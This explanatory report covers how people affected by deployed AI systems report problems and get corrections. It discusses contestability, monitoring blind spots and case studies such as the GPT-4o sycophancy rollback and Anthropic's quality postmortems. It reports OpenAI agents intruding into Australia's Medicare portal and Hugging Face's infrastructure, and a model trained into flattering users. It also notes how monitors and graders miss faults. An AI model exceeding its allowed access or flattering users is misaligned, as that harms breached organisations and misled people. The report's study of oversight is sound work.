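# How people affected by a deployed AI system can report problems and get them corrected

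## Who is affected, what they can report and what counts as a correction

Companies, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems to answer questions, write up medical visits, score loan applications and carry out tasks on the internet. Some of these systems harm people or serve them badly. Those people can complain to the organisation that runs the system, a regulator or a court, and sometimes they get something changed. The organisation can also look for problems without waiting for a complaint, by testing the system, studying how people use it and running automated checks on live traffic. Both approaches take money and attention, and each finds problems that the other misses.

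Testing before release does not make either of them unnecessary. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review from the US standards agency NIST, points out that testers mostly work in controlled settings, that an AI system may respond differently to the same input at different times, and that real use varies in ways tests do not reproduce.

An *affected party* is anyone affected by an AI system's output or actions, whether or not they use the system. The *operator* is the developer or deployer that runs the system and can change it.

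### Four affected parties

Chatbot users are the most familiar group of affected people. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained online that the new version validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. About a week later OpenAI carried out a *rollback*, replacing the deployed version with an earlier one. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) argue that OpenAI had not foreseen the problem and noticed it because enough people posted about the same thing. They also count users' friends and relatives among those who might report. In one of their sample reports, someone says the model has been telling their partner for two weeks that the partner is a "chosen one". The partner may be happy with the conversation and so have no reason to report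 it.

A chatbot might invent a criminal conviction for a schoolteacher who has never used it. The false statement appears in a stranger's conversation, and she will hear of it only if someone, such as a parent or an employer, brings it up. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that people can lose their jobs and reputations because of such false content. It can also spread into search results and from there into the training data of other systems. The operator may well have a record of the conversation, but nothing in that record marks the conviction as fictitious.

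When an algorithm scores someone for a loan or a job, the lender or employer tells her the result. She may not know that an algorithm produced it, what information the algorithm used or how other applicants fared.

An affected party can also be an organisation. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions by itself, broke into a statistics portal while researching medical spending. The portal belonged to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent read parts of internal program files, but OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, and emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10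 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports the Australian prime minister's statement that investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that an OpenAI executive agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

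Services Australia could not have reported a breach it did not know about, but other victims do notice intrusions. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, caught an autonomous agent inside its infrastructure in July, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI was responsible for that attack too, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* says that the review OpenAI started afterwards turned up the Medicare breach. Hugging Face's detection of one intrusion thus led OpenAI to find another in its logs.

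A *report* is a statement by an affected party that a particular system did something wrong or unsuitable. An *appeal* is a report that asks the operator to review and change one decision or output, as the loan applicant would. An *internal signal* is evidence of a problem that the operator gets from the system or its usage data without anyone reporting it. OpenAI's log review produced one. A *monitor* is an automated check that reads live inputs, outputs or the internal workings of the model and flags some of them. The log review covered runs that had already finished, so it was not a monitor. A monitor that had flagged the agent in June might have stopped it.

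### Broken rules, misfits and conflicts

People who report a problem may make quite different claims about it. Suppose a lender's model estimates the probability that each applicant will repay, and the lender approves everyone above 0.8. The model gives one applicant 0.7, so the lender refuses the loan.

Perhaps the lender recorded her salary wrongly, and the correct figure would have put her at 0.85. In that case, she should have had the loan under the lender's own rules.

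Perhaps, though, her file is accurate and 0.7 is a fair estimate for people with files like hers. About seven in ten such applicants would repay, but the rule turns them all away. She may be one of those who would repay, for example because she has signed a contract for a better-paid job, which the application form has no box for. Her rejection would then be a *misfit*, a case in which the system works as designed but the design does not suit the person or the situation.

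If the lender lowered the bar to 0.65, the seven would get their loans, but so would the other three, who would end up with debts they cannot pay. The lender would lose money on those three. A complaint concerns a *conflict* when what helps one affected party harms another, and making the individual file more accurate will not remove that conflict.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) gives a formal account that helps to distinguish these claims. Let *y* be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. A lender who wants to lend only to people who repay would ideally decide according to *y*, but nobody can observe *y* in advance. So the lender adopts the rule of approving her if *p*(*x*) > *τ*, where *x* is her true characteristics, *p*(*x*) is the true probability of repayment given those characteristics, and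 *τ* is a threshold reflecting how much risk of error the lender accepts. In practice, the lender has only a model's estimate of *p*, which it applies to whatever characteristics it has on file.

If the actual decision differs from what the rule would give with the true *p* and *x*, the system has broken its own rule. If the rule gives one answer and *y* another, the result is a misfit. Freiesleben and colleagues hold that the applicant has grounds to challenge both, because each time she can appeal to principles the lender already accepts. They deliberately leave aside objections to the principles themselves. A student might say that a school should not punish the use of AI in exams at all, or that its cheating detector runs at a threshold where too many innocent people are accused. An operator who opens a reporting channel will receive such complaints too. The complaint about the threshold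 is a conflict, because a stricter test for accusing students also lets more cheats through.

Misfits can occur in systems that don't use a scoring formula. Hopkins and colleagues describe a retailer that buys a customer-service chatbot from a vendor. The underlying model correctly follows its provider's safety rules when it refuses questions about cleaning products or BB guns, but these are reasonable questions to ask a shop that sells them, and the refusals are useless to the customer.

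### Why a check written in advance has trouble with misfits

A check that an operator writes in advance compares the system's behaviour with something the operator already expects. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, each with a guiding question. The question for functionality is whether the system continues to "work as intended"; others concern steady service, security against attack and compliance with regulations. The lender's model and the retailer's chatbot could pass all of these checks because the fault lies in what the operator intended.

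The operator may also lack the facts that would expose a misfit. The lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so it has no outcome to check the refusal against. Rao and colleagues list this shortage of "ground truth", meaning correct answers to compare outputs with, among the main barriers to monitoring. They add that usage data often don't show what a user was trying to do. Participants in NIST's workshops also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are plentiful. A lender that searches this way would miss job contracts that its form does not ask about.

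A conflict is difficult partly because it requires judgement. A monitor can count refusals and defaults, but a person has to decide how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one default. It also matters whose losses are counted. The schoolteacher and the chatbot user's partner generate no usage data of their own, so a metric of user satisfaction could improve while their situation got worse.

Monitoring can still catch misfits. Once somebody has described one, the operator can often write a check for it. Some tools also search without a fixed list of faults. Anthropic's Clio, for instance, groups conversations with its Claude models by similarity to reveal uses that nobody anticipated. Dai and colleagues consider such tools complementary to reports, because a collection of all conversations differs from a set of accounts in which people say what went wrong for them. Reports include the complainant's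 own circumstances, which the advance check lacked. But reports miss harms that nobody notices, or that are spread so thinly over thousands of people that no single person could see them.

### Who runs the channel

Dai and colleagues distinguish reporting channels by the organisation that administers them, and the choice largely settles what can happen to a report.

The operator knows the most about the system. It knows when it released updates, can pull more data to put a complaint in context, and can change the system directly. But it can also define the reporting channel so narrowly that it excludes awkward complaints, or read the results and do nothing.

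An organisation that uses the system but does not own it can also run a reporting channel. Dai and colleagues give the example of a hospital system that collects clinicians' comments about an AI scribe, which writes notes of medical appointments. The hospital also has the notes and the clinicians' edits to them. If the scribe kept making mistakes about medicines that patients must take on a schedule, the hospital could warn its staff and press the vendor for a fix, but it could not change the product itself.

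An outsider, such as a government body or a charity, typically knows little beyond what people report to it and cannot change the system. Its strength is that it can apply pressure through the press or the law. A charity that collected complaints from a bank's loan applicants might find evidence of discrimination that the bank did not want to look for.

Often no single organisation sees the whole problem. Hopkins and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital where one company's software transcribes doctors' dictation and another company's model uses the resulting records to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The transcription company releases an update that is better overall but worse at recognising certain medical terms spoken in some accents. The sepsis model's estimates then become less accurate. Its maker may not know that the transcription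 company exists, and the transcription company may not know that its update has affected any sepsis scores. If a patient complains to the hospital, it can stop using the sepsis model but cannot fix the transcription. Hopkins and colleagues warn that people in this position may be passed from one support desk to the next.

### Contestability, redress and correction

Researchers discuss much of this under the names *contestability* and *redress*. The legal scholar Marco Almada, quoted in *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025), calls a system contestable by design if its builders let users and third parties "effectively seek human intervention" in an automated decision. An explanation is only part of the procedure that the article draws from earlier work. The person also learns of the decision and that they can contest it, and has some way to trigger a review. *Towards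 Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) adds that people should be able to demand a justification of why the decision was right, as well as a factual account of how it was made. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) makes a credible second look central, one that is impartial, follows a known timetable and feeds its results back into the rules. This feedback matters for people whose cases the rules don't fit, because a reviewer who applies the same rule to the same file will reach the same answer. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), on AI in the public sector, likewise concludes that individual challenges cannot help citizens when the policy built into a system rests on the wrong values. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) observes that many affected people also lack the legal and technical resources to contest anything.

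Redress concerns what the injured party gets. Hopkins and colleagues divide it into recourse, which halts the harm; repair, which tries to restore the person's earlier position; reparation, which compensates them; and prevention, which stops the harm from occurring. Freiesleben and colleagues use "recourse" differently, to mean advice for someone who accepts a decision and wants a different one next time, such as "pay off your other loans". They contrast it with contesting a decision as mistaken.

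A *correction* is any change made because of a problem, from reversing one decision to withdrawing the whole system. Granting the applicant her loan is a correction even if the threshold stays at 0.8 for everybody else. Adding a box to the form or returning to an earlier version of the system is also a correction. An explanation, an apology or compensation alone is not, because it leaves the decision and the system as they were.

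### From problem to correction

Getting from a problem to a lasting correction takes seven steps: detect, receive, check, aggregate, correct, verify and tell the reporter. Either an affected party detects the problem or the operator does, through an internal signal. An affected party must also decide to report it, and the *reporting rate* is the share of people encountering a problem who report it. The message must then reach someone who will read it. OpenAI's email to Services Australia, a warning from an operator to an affected party, went to an inbox for public tip-offs at 2.42 in the morning, and staff found it in a daily sweep almost 36 hours later. The following Monday, they began to check whether the flaw was real.

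A confirmed report may still describe a one-off problem. *Aggregation* combines many reports to learn how the system behaves in general, which helps the operator choose between reversing one decision and changing the system for everyone. After the correction, someone has to verify that the problem has gone and that the change has not caused a new one. The operator then owes the reporter an answer. The schoolteacher cannot see what the chatbot tells strangers about her, so without an answer it is hard for her to find out whether the problem has stopped.

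## What internal monitoring detects and what it misses

The problems an internal signal can reveal depend on the standard the operator chose beforehand. For example, a test of a system's arithmetic won't show whether it flatters users. Operators commonly use six kinds of signal.

| Internal signal | Raw material | Fixed in advance | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Answers to prepared prompts | The prompts and the marking scheme | Behaviour that no prompt brings out |
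| A/B tests and usage metrics | Ratings, choices and return visits of users on different versions | Which numbers count as success | Harm that users enjoy, and harm to anyone else |
| Automated graders on live conversations | Real messages and answers | The definition of a bad conversation and the threshold for a flag | Cases outside the definition |
| Clustering | A batch of real conversations | The measure of similarity and the number of groups | Whether the conversations in a group did any harm |
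| Drift statistics | Counts from live traffic, now and in an earlier period | The things to count and the size of change that matters | Faults that were there from the start |
| The model's uncertainty or reasoning | Its probabilities for the next word, or the text it writes while working something out | The threshold, or the content to look for | Confident mistakes |

### The GPT-4o update

The sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which flattered users or agreed with whatever they said, passed the tests that OpenAI relied on. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the checks the company runs before releasing a new version. OpenAI tested the model's personality and its answers to prepared questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding. Experienced staff also talked to it at length, which the company calls a "vibe check". Safety tests, which could block a launch,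 dealt mostly with malicious users but included some questions about suicide and health. Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between paired answers and their patterns of use.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

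The model generally did well on OpenAI's prepared tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave, discouraged it and some of its researchers were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots. The company went with the test results over the testers' impressions and released the model.

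The A/B test measured what it was meant to measure. A New York Times article, reprinted by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reports that users preferred the winning candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. A flattering model does well on both measures. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with users who tire of flattery, but not with those drawn in by it, who will still be satisfied months later.

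Accounts differ on how clearly the testers objected. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. According to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's reporting, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management went ahead for the sake of engagement. The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. If this account is right, an internal check found the problem and managers overruled it. In both accounts, people talking to the model came closer to identifying the fault than any of the metrics did.

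The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Over the following two days OpenAI watched early usage and "internal signals, including user feedback", and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

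### Complaints or internal signals?

OpenAI's phrase covers both reports, such as a message that the model flatters its user, and truly internal signals, such as a change in how long people chat. Dai and colleagues credit the public complaints.

The timing fits their account. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reports that on the Sunday when OpenAI reached its conclusion, its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly acknowledged that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model too sycophantic. The Decoder (2025) places his remarks after a wave of complaints on social media, and OpenAI's first statement thanked everyone who had spoken up. It is also hard to see which usage metric would have revealed the problem, since such metrics had looked favourable before launch and OpenAI names none that worsened afterwards.

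However, OpenAI had private feedback that outsiders cannot see, and Dai and colleagues present their explanation of Twitter's role as a conjecture. OpenAI probably learned what was wrong from both private and public complaints. Only the company could show which reached its decision-makers first, by publishing when each arrived.

OpenAI's dates may also make detection look faster than it was. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's 'Annoying' Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* reproduces a post of 18 April, six days before the rollout began, in which a user calls ChatGPT "the biggest suckup I've ever met". eWeek's *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* links similar complaints to an earlier update, on 27 March. So some users had been describing the fault for at least nine days before OpenAI acted. The Decoder reports that the March version, to which OpenAI returned, also had a sycophancy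 problem, so the rollback probably removed only the worst of the fault.

Sycophancy was also an easy fault to complain about publicly because, as Dai and colleagues point out, it seemed to affect everybody and produced funny or alarming screenshots. Complaints about a fault that affects a small group, or that looks dull in a screenshot, may never spread.

### Faults that disappear in an average

A fault can be obvious to some users and almost invisible in the operator's figures. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), users began complaining in early August 2025 that answers from its Claude models had got worse. On 5 August, a routing fault had started sending about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to the wrong servers. Staff could not tell the first complaints from the usual variation in feedback. They opened an investigation in late August, after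 the complaints had persisted and become more frequent.

By then there were more faults. A change on 25 August occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Another change exposed a bug that sometimes made the system discard the most probable next word. On 29 August, a routine adjustment to the balance of traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. This misrouting affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.

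Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of Claude's answers are normally poor, and that half of the misrouted ones are. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall share of poor answers is

0.992 × 5% + 0.008 × 50% ≈ 5.4%.

An operator could easily overlook that rise. But Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too. A small fraction of users would have seen about half of their answers fail.

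A drift statistic is a common way of looking for such changes. The operator sorts outputs into categories and compares their shares with those in an earlier period. One widely used measure, the population stability index, is

PSI = Σ (*qᵢ* − *pᵢ*) ln(*qᵢ*/*pᵢ*),

where *pᵢ* is the share in category *i* during the earlier period and *qᵢ* is the share now. It is zero if nothing has changed, and a common rule of thumb is to investigate above 0.1. Moving from 5% to 5.4% poor answers gives about 0.0003. With millions of requests a more sensitive statistical test could pick up the difference, but the operator would first need a reliable way to recognise a poor answer, and the share also shifts with whatever people happen to be asking that day.

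Drift is much easier to see in events that almost never happen, such as foreign characters appearing in answers to English questions. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. But operators can only detect this kind of drift if someone thinks to count the events. A drift statistic also doesn't show whether a change is for the better, and it stays at zero for a lending model that has treated some applicants badly since launch.

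Anthropic's other tests missed the degradation partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches the right answer. Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis by limiting engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback. A report can therefore be valuable even after the operator knows something is wrong, because it includes an example that engineers are allowed to look at.

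User reports also had weaknesses. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, so users contradicted one another, and many saw nothing wrong. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic adjustment. Specific examples were more useful. After users described problems with an older model, Opus 3, that matched the word-selection bug, Anthropic reversed the change for that model too.

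Much the same thing happened the following spring in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes users reporting wildly different symptoms, which Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces to three separate changes:

- On 4 March 2026 the company reduced the amount of reasoning that Claude did by default, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly less intelligent answers and much shorter waits. Users said they would rather wait, and on 7 April Anthropic changed the setting back.
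- On 26 March it released code that should have cleared Claude's old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. The code went on clearing it at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation staff ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop, and they removed the instruction on 20 April.

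Anthropic's tests correctly measured the loss of quality from reduced reasoning, but the company misjudged how much users would mind it. The forgetful sessions came from an ordinary bug that got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and the staff's own use of the product. Two unrelated internal experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. A suitable test existed for the problem with short answers, but nobody ran it before the release.

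After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous testing of its live systems. The 2026 faults arose in the software around the model, and the company says that its API, the service through which other programs call Claude directly, was unaffected. So the new checks may have worked for the kinds of faults they were built to catch. Better tools will catch some of what users catch now. When Anthropic later gave the faulty session code and enough of its context to two of its models, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

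OpenAI and Anthropic wrote these accounts after users had complained loudly. A company has much less reason to publish a postmortem of a fault that its tests caught before release. The cases are therefore good evidence that users sometimes notice faults first, but we cannot estimate from them how often this happens.

### Can a model notice what users notice?

Language models produce some evidence about their own mistakes. At each step, the model assigns a probability *p* to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The entropy of these probabilities, −Σ *p* ln *p*, measures the uncertainty in the prediction. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while two tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1% give 0.06. An operator can flag answers with high entropy for review.

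High entropy may only mean that there are several good ways to finish a sentence, though, and a model can be wrong when entropy is low. Anthropic's foreign-character fault assigned high probabilities to tokens that should have been rare, so a check based on those probabilities could have classed the faulty output as confident. There is also little reason to expect high entropy in flattering answers from a model whose training rewarded flattery.

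Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can search that text for problems, such as a plan to get around a restriction. The monitor can find a problem only if the model writes it down and the operator has thought to look for it.

Operators can also ask a second model to grade the answers. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested how much a user's comment adds to what models can find unaided. They took 500 difficult requests about subjects such as programming, mathematics and logic, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash plant four kinds of fault in the answers, producing 2,000 faulty answers. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive accounts is missing its condition, so it deletes every account. A model tried to improve each faulty answer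 twice, once with a simulated user's comment explaining what to fix and once without. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then checked whether the fault was gone.

Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the planted faults without comments and 95.6% with them. It fixed 89.7% when the comment was only that the answer was wrong. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, gained far more from comments, going from 42.7% to 77.9% according to the paper's main text, or from 49.2% to 80.8% according to one of its tables. On 1,000 examples from real conversations in which users had objected to an answer, comments raised Gemini's success rate from 70% to 89% and Qwen's from 26% to 53%.

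The paper's title overstates these results, because the larger model fixed most of the faults without any comment. A model can also be expected to do better after someone tells it what to fix, especially when the judge marks the result against the same comment.

The judge's mistakes matter more for monitoring. The researchers took the cases in which the revision made with the comment fixed the fault and the one made without it did not, then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare the two without seeing the comment. It should have preferred the corrected revision every time. For the larger model's revisions, it did so in 54.6% of the planted cases and 34% of the real ones, and in the rest it preferred the faulty revision or called a tie. For the smaller model's revisions, it preferred the corrected one in 80.9% of the planted cases and 54% of the real ones. The researchers found that improvements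 in style swayed it.

Gemini 3 Flash then judged the smaller model's revisions. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the original fault unaided, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed the comment. This suggests that a grader tends to miss faults it could not have corrected itself. An operator can reduce the problem by choosing a grader more capable than the system it checks, but may not have one if that system is its best model.

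These findings are better supported for planted faults than for real ones. The researchers measured how closely the automated check agreed with human judges on whether a fault was gone, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.81 for the planted faults but only 0.24 for the real conversations. Nobody checked the comparisons between revisions by hand, because the answers were too long and too specialised.

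More importantly for misfits, the researchers discarded about half of the real comments because these did not apply to everyone who might ask the same question, such as a user's comment that a pasta recipe should be vegan. These comments describe the person's own situation, which is where reports ought to have their greatest advantage. The experiment also starts from answers that somebody has already objected to, whereas a monitor has to find them among millions of ordinary ones.

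### Looking for problems nobody has named

Anthropic introduced its clustering tool, Clio, in 2024, and Dai and colleagues still used it as their example of the approach in June 2026. Clio applies the *k*-means method to a fixed batch of conversations. It represents each conversation as a point, with similar conversations close together, and picks *k* starting centres. It assigns each conversation to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average position of its group, repeating both steps until the groups settle. Claude then writes a label for each group.

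A program that groups conversations by topic can reveal unexpected uses, but a label such as "questions about medication" doesn't show whether the answers were good, so a person or a grader still has to read some of them. Faults that occur across topics are harder to find, because flattery about business plans and flattery about poems, for example, will end up in different groups.

Outsiders can do something similar with public posts. Dai and colleagues describe an analysis of Reddit's ChatGPT forum in which posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support appeared to grow substantially after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. They say an observer could have seen this almost as it happened. A year later, OpenAI named the use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice as one of the biggest lessons of the sycophancy episode and said this use had not been a primary focus. An observer could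 not have told from the forum how common such use was, but OpenAI could have counted it in the conversations it held.

### Harm that people welcome or do not notice

In March 2025, before the sycophantic update, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received many puzzling emails. The senders said that the chatbot understood them as no person ever had, so anyone sorting the emails into praise and complaints would have counted them as praise. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, describes them as one of the first signs that ChatGPT was destabilising some of its users.

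A metric of satisfaction fails here for the same reason that reports do, since both depend on the user's opinion of the conversation. To find this kind of harm an operator needs a standard that does not depend on that opinion. OpenAI published figures from such a standard in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), on 27 October. The company had written detailed guides to the signs of distress and to good and bad responses, which outside clinicians helped to review, and used them to measure live traffic. It estimated the following rates among people who use ChatGPT in a given week:

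| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Approximate number, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The percentages are OpenAI's estimates. The numbers of people come from applying them to the total of more than 800 million weekly users given in Çelebi (2025), *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*. The groups overlap, and OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

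Rare events are hard to measure even with a good grader. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, or 500 in every million. A grader that caught 99% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of all other messages would find 495 of the 500 but also flag 9,995 others, so fewer than one flag in twenty would be right. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more people in danger. OpenAI has also acknowledged cases where ChatGPT failed to block harmful content, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity.

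More than 170 clinicians contributed to OpenAI's work, and when they judged whether particular responses were desirable, they agreed 71–77% of the time. An operator that wants a standard independent of its users' opinions has to pay for this expertise and accept a good deal of disagreement among the experts.

The October figures show that monitoring can find far more people in serious difficulty than any complaints desk could. They are weaker evidence that it finds unreported harm, because a person may mention suicide to ChatGPT and get a helpful reply. OpenAI says that an update cut the rate of replies that fell short of its standards on suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%, but it does not give the rate before or after, so outsiders cannot work out how many people got a bad reply. It also does not say how many of those people complained. Comparing the conversations that OpenAI's graders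 flagged with those that users reported would show how much the two overlap.

OpenAI found the Medicare breach in its own logs, which is a clearer case of an operator finding what the affected party had missed. The evidence of wrongdoing was in the agent's actions, whereas a conversation that slowly makes someone's delusion worse may contain no single message that looks wrong.

OpenAI did not add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests until the October announcement, seven months after the emails. Dai and colleagues write that no OpenAI post had explicitly addressed the "spiritual delusions" that people were describing on Reddit in spring 2025. The October post does address delusional beliefs and gives an example of how ChatGPT should respond to them. But OpenAI had received signs of these problems from outside the company well before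 it published any measurement of them.

A grader also has to read enough of the conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that an ordinary request can mean something different after earlier signs of distress, which may be in a separate chat. The company now has a model write short "safety summaries" of these signs, which ChatGPT can use later if a serious risk appears. In OpenAI's tests on difficult cases spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

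The summaries reduce users' privacy, because the operator has to keep notes on some of their worst moments. OpenAI says it limits what the summaries contain and how long it keeps them. So far it uses them only for risks of suicide, self-harm and violence towards others, so they would not help a contented user whose chatbot has spent two weeks telling him he is a chosen one.

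## Opening a reporting channel to users and to people who never used the system

A man whose chatbot tells him he is a chosen one is unlikely to complain, but his partner might. Whether the complaint is acted on depends first on how the operator has designed its reporting channel. The operator has to decide who may report, where they can find the channel, what they must fill in, whether they must give a name, what evidence they need and whether to pay them.

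### Who may report

A channel for users only is the easiest to build. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) point out in *Constraining Participation* that ChatGPT's feedback buttons appear under the model's answers, so people have to send a prompt before they can give feedback. The operator then knows exactly which answer a complaint is about. If anyone can report, staff will get more complaints they cannot match to a conversation, and troublemakers will find it easier to flood the channel. Dai and colleagues take the risk of flooding seriously and point to review bombing, in which a crowd posts hostile reviews all at once.

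A reporting channel open only to users excludes a chatbot user's partner, as well as a schoolteacher wrongly described by a chatbot as having a criminal record. In a hospital where staff use the system, such a channel excludes the patients.

In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied comments from physicians in a large US hospital system who had chosen to use Abridge's AI scribe. The physicians could type a comment about each note in the scribe's app. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 physicians used the scribe in 50,123 appointments. Fifty-five of them commented, on a total of 467 appointments (0.93%), and one physician wrote 151 of the comments.

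The few comments that arrived were useful. The researchers set aside 77 that had nothing to do with safety and used software to group the other 390 by topic. The largest group, with 72 comments, was about medication. Physicians reported misspelt drug names, wrong doses and vague instructions for coming off a drug gradually. Another 59 comments described discussions that the scribe had left out or recorded badly, such as a conversation about the risks of an operation. In 37 comments, physicians reported that the scribe had mixed up who said what or who was in the room. Some notes listed illnesses that the patient did not have.

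Reading all the comments would have taken the hospital very little time, since they averaged less than one a day. But the hospital cannot tell how often the scribe makes mistakes without auditing the notes themselves. One sleep specialist who commented often seems to account for a whole group of 67 comments about sleep medicine. Physicians who wrote nothing may have had no problems, or may have corrected the notes without telling anyone. The hospital could look for those corrections in the record of edits, which is an internal signal.

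Patients could not use the comment box because it was in the physicians' app. The app is a sensible place to ask physicians about their notes, but patients know things that their physicians do not. For example, if a patient mentions her sister's diabetes and the scribe records it as the patient's own, a physician checking the note at the end of a long day may miss the error. The patient would probably spot it at once if she read the note.

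Dai and colleagues list patients among the people a reporting channel might serve, but their example of a channel for an AI scribe covers only the healthcare workers who use the scribe. A hospital that wanted to hear from patients could put a link for reporting mistakes wherever patients read their notes. Staff would then have to separate the scribe's errors from patients' disagreements with the physician, which would take more work than reading the physicians' comments.

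### Where people find the channel

A button beside the output reaches people while the problem is in front of them. Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey gives a picture of how the early users of ChatGPT treated such buttons. In May 2023, about six months after the chatbot's release, 526 users answered questions about the feedback they had given:

- 76.0% had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down.
- 62.9% had asked for a second answer and then rated it against the original.
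- 29.0% had written something in a text box.

These figures are not reporting rates, because a thumbs up is not a complaint and the researchers were looking for people who had given feedback. They asked about feedback when screening paid participants, and also recruited on AI forums and through their own social media accounts. More than three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and Cooper and Zafiroglu warn that the sample does not represent ChatGPT's users.

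Some people did not notice a feedback button even though it appeared under every answer. Of the 78 respondents who had not used any of the three kinds of feedback, 34.6% said they had not known about the option, which was the most common reason given.

A separate web page can serve people who have never used the system, but only if they know it exists. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 forms for reporting problems with AI and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to had not heard of OpenAI's and Anthropic's forms, or could not tell which form was meant for which problem. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. A schoolteacher outside the industry will have even more trouble finding the right channel.

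Longpre and colleagues looked at the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, when the three best-known chatbot companies offered the following:

- OpenAI had a "Report Content" form for outputs that broke its policies or did not meet expectations. It had designed the form for people who use its systems. A separate form, hosted by the bug-reporting platform Bugcrowd, took security problems.
- Anthropic had a form for security problems on a similar platform, HackerOne.
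- Google had a form for security problems in its AI products and sent complaints about content elsewhere. Members of the public could report illegal content through a separate legal process.

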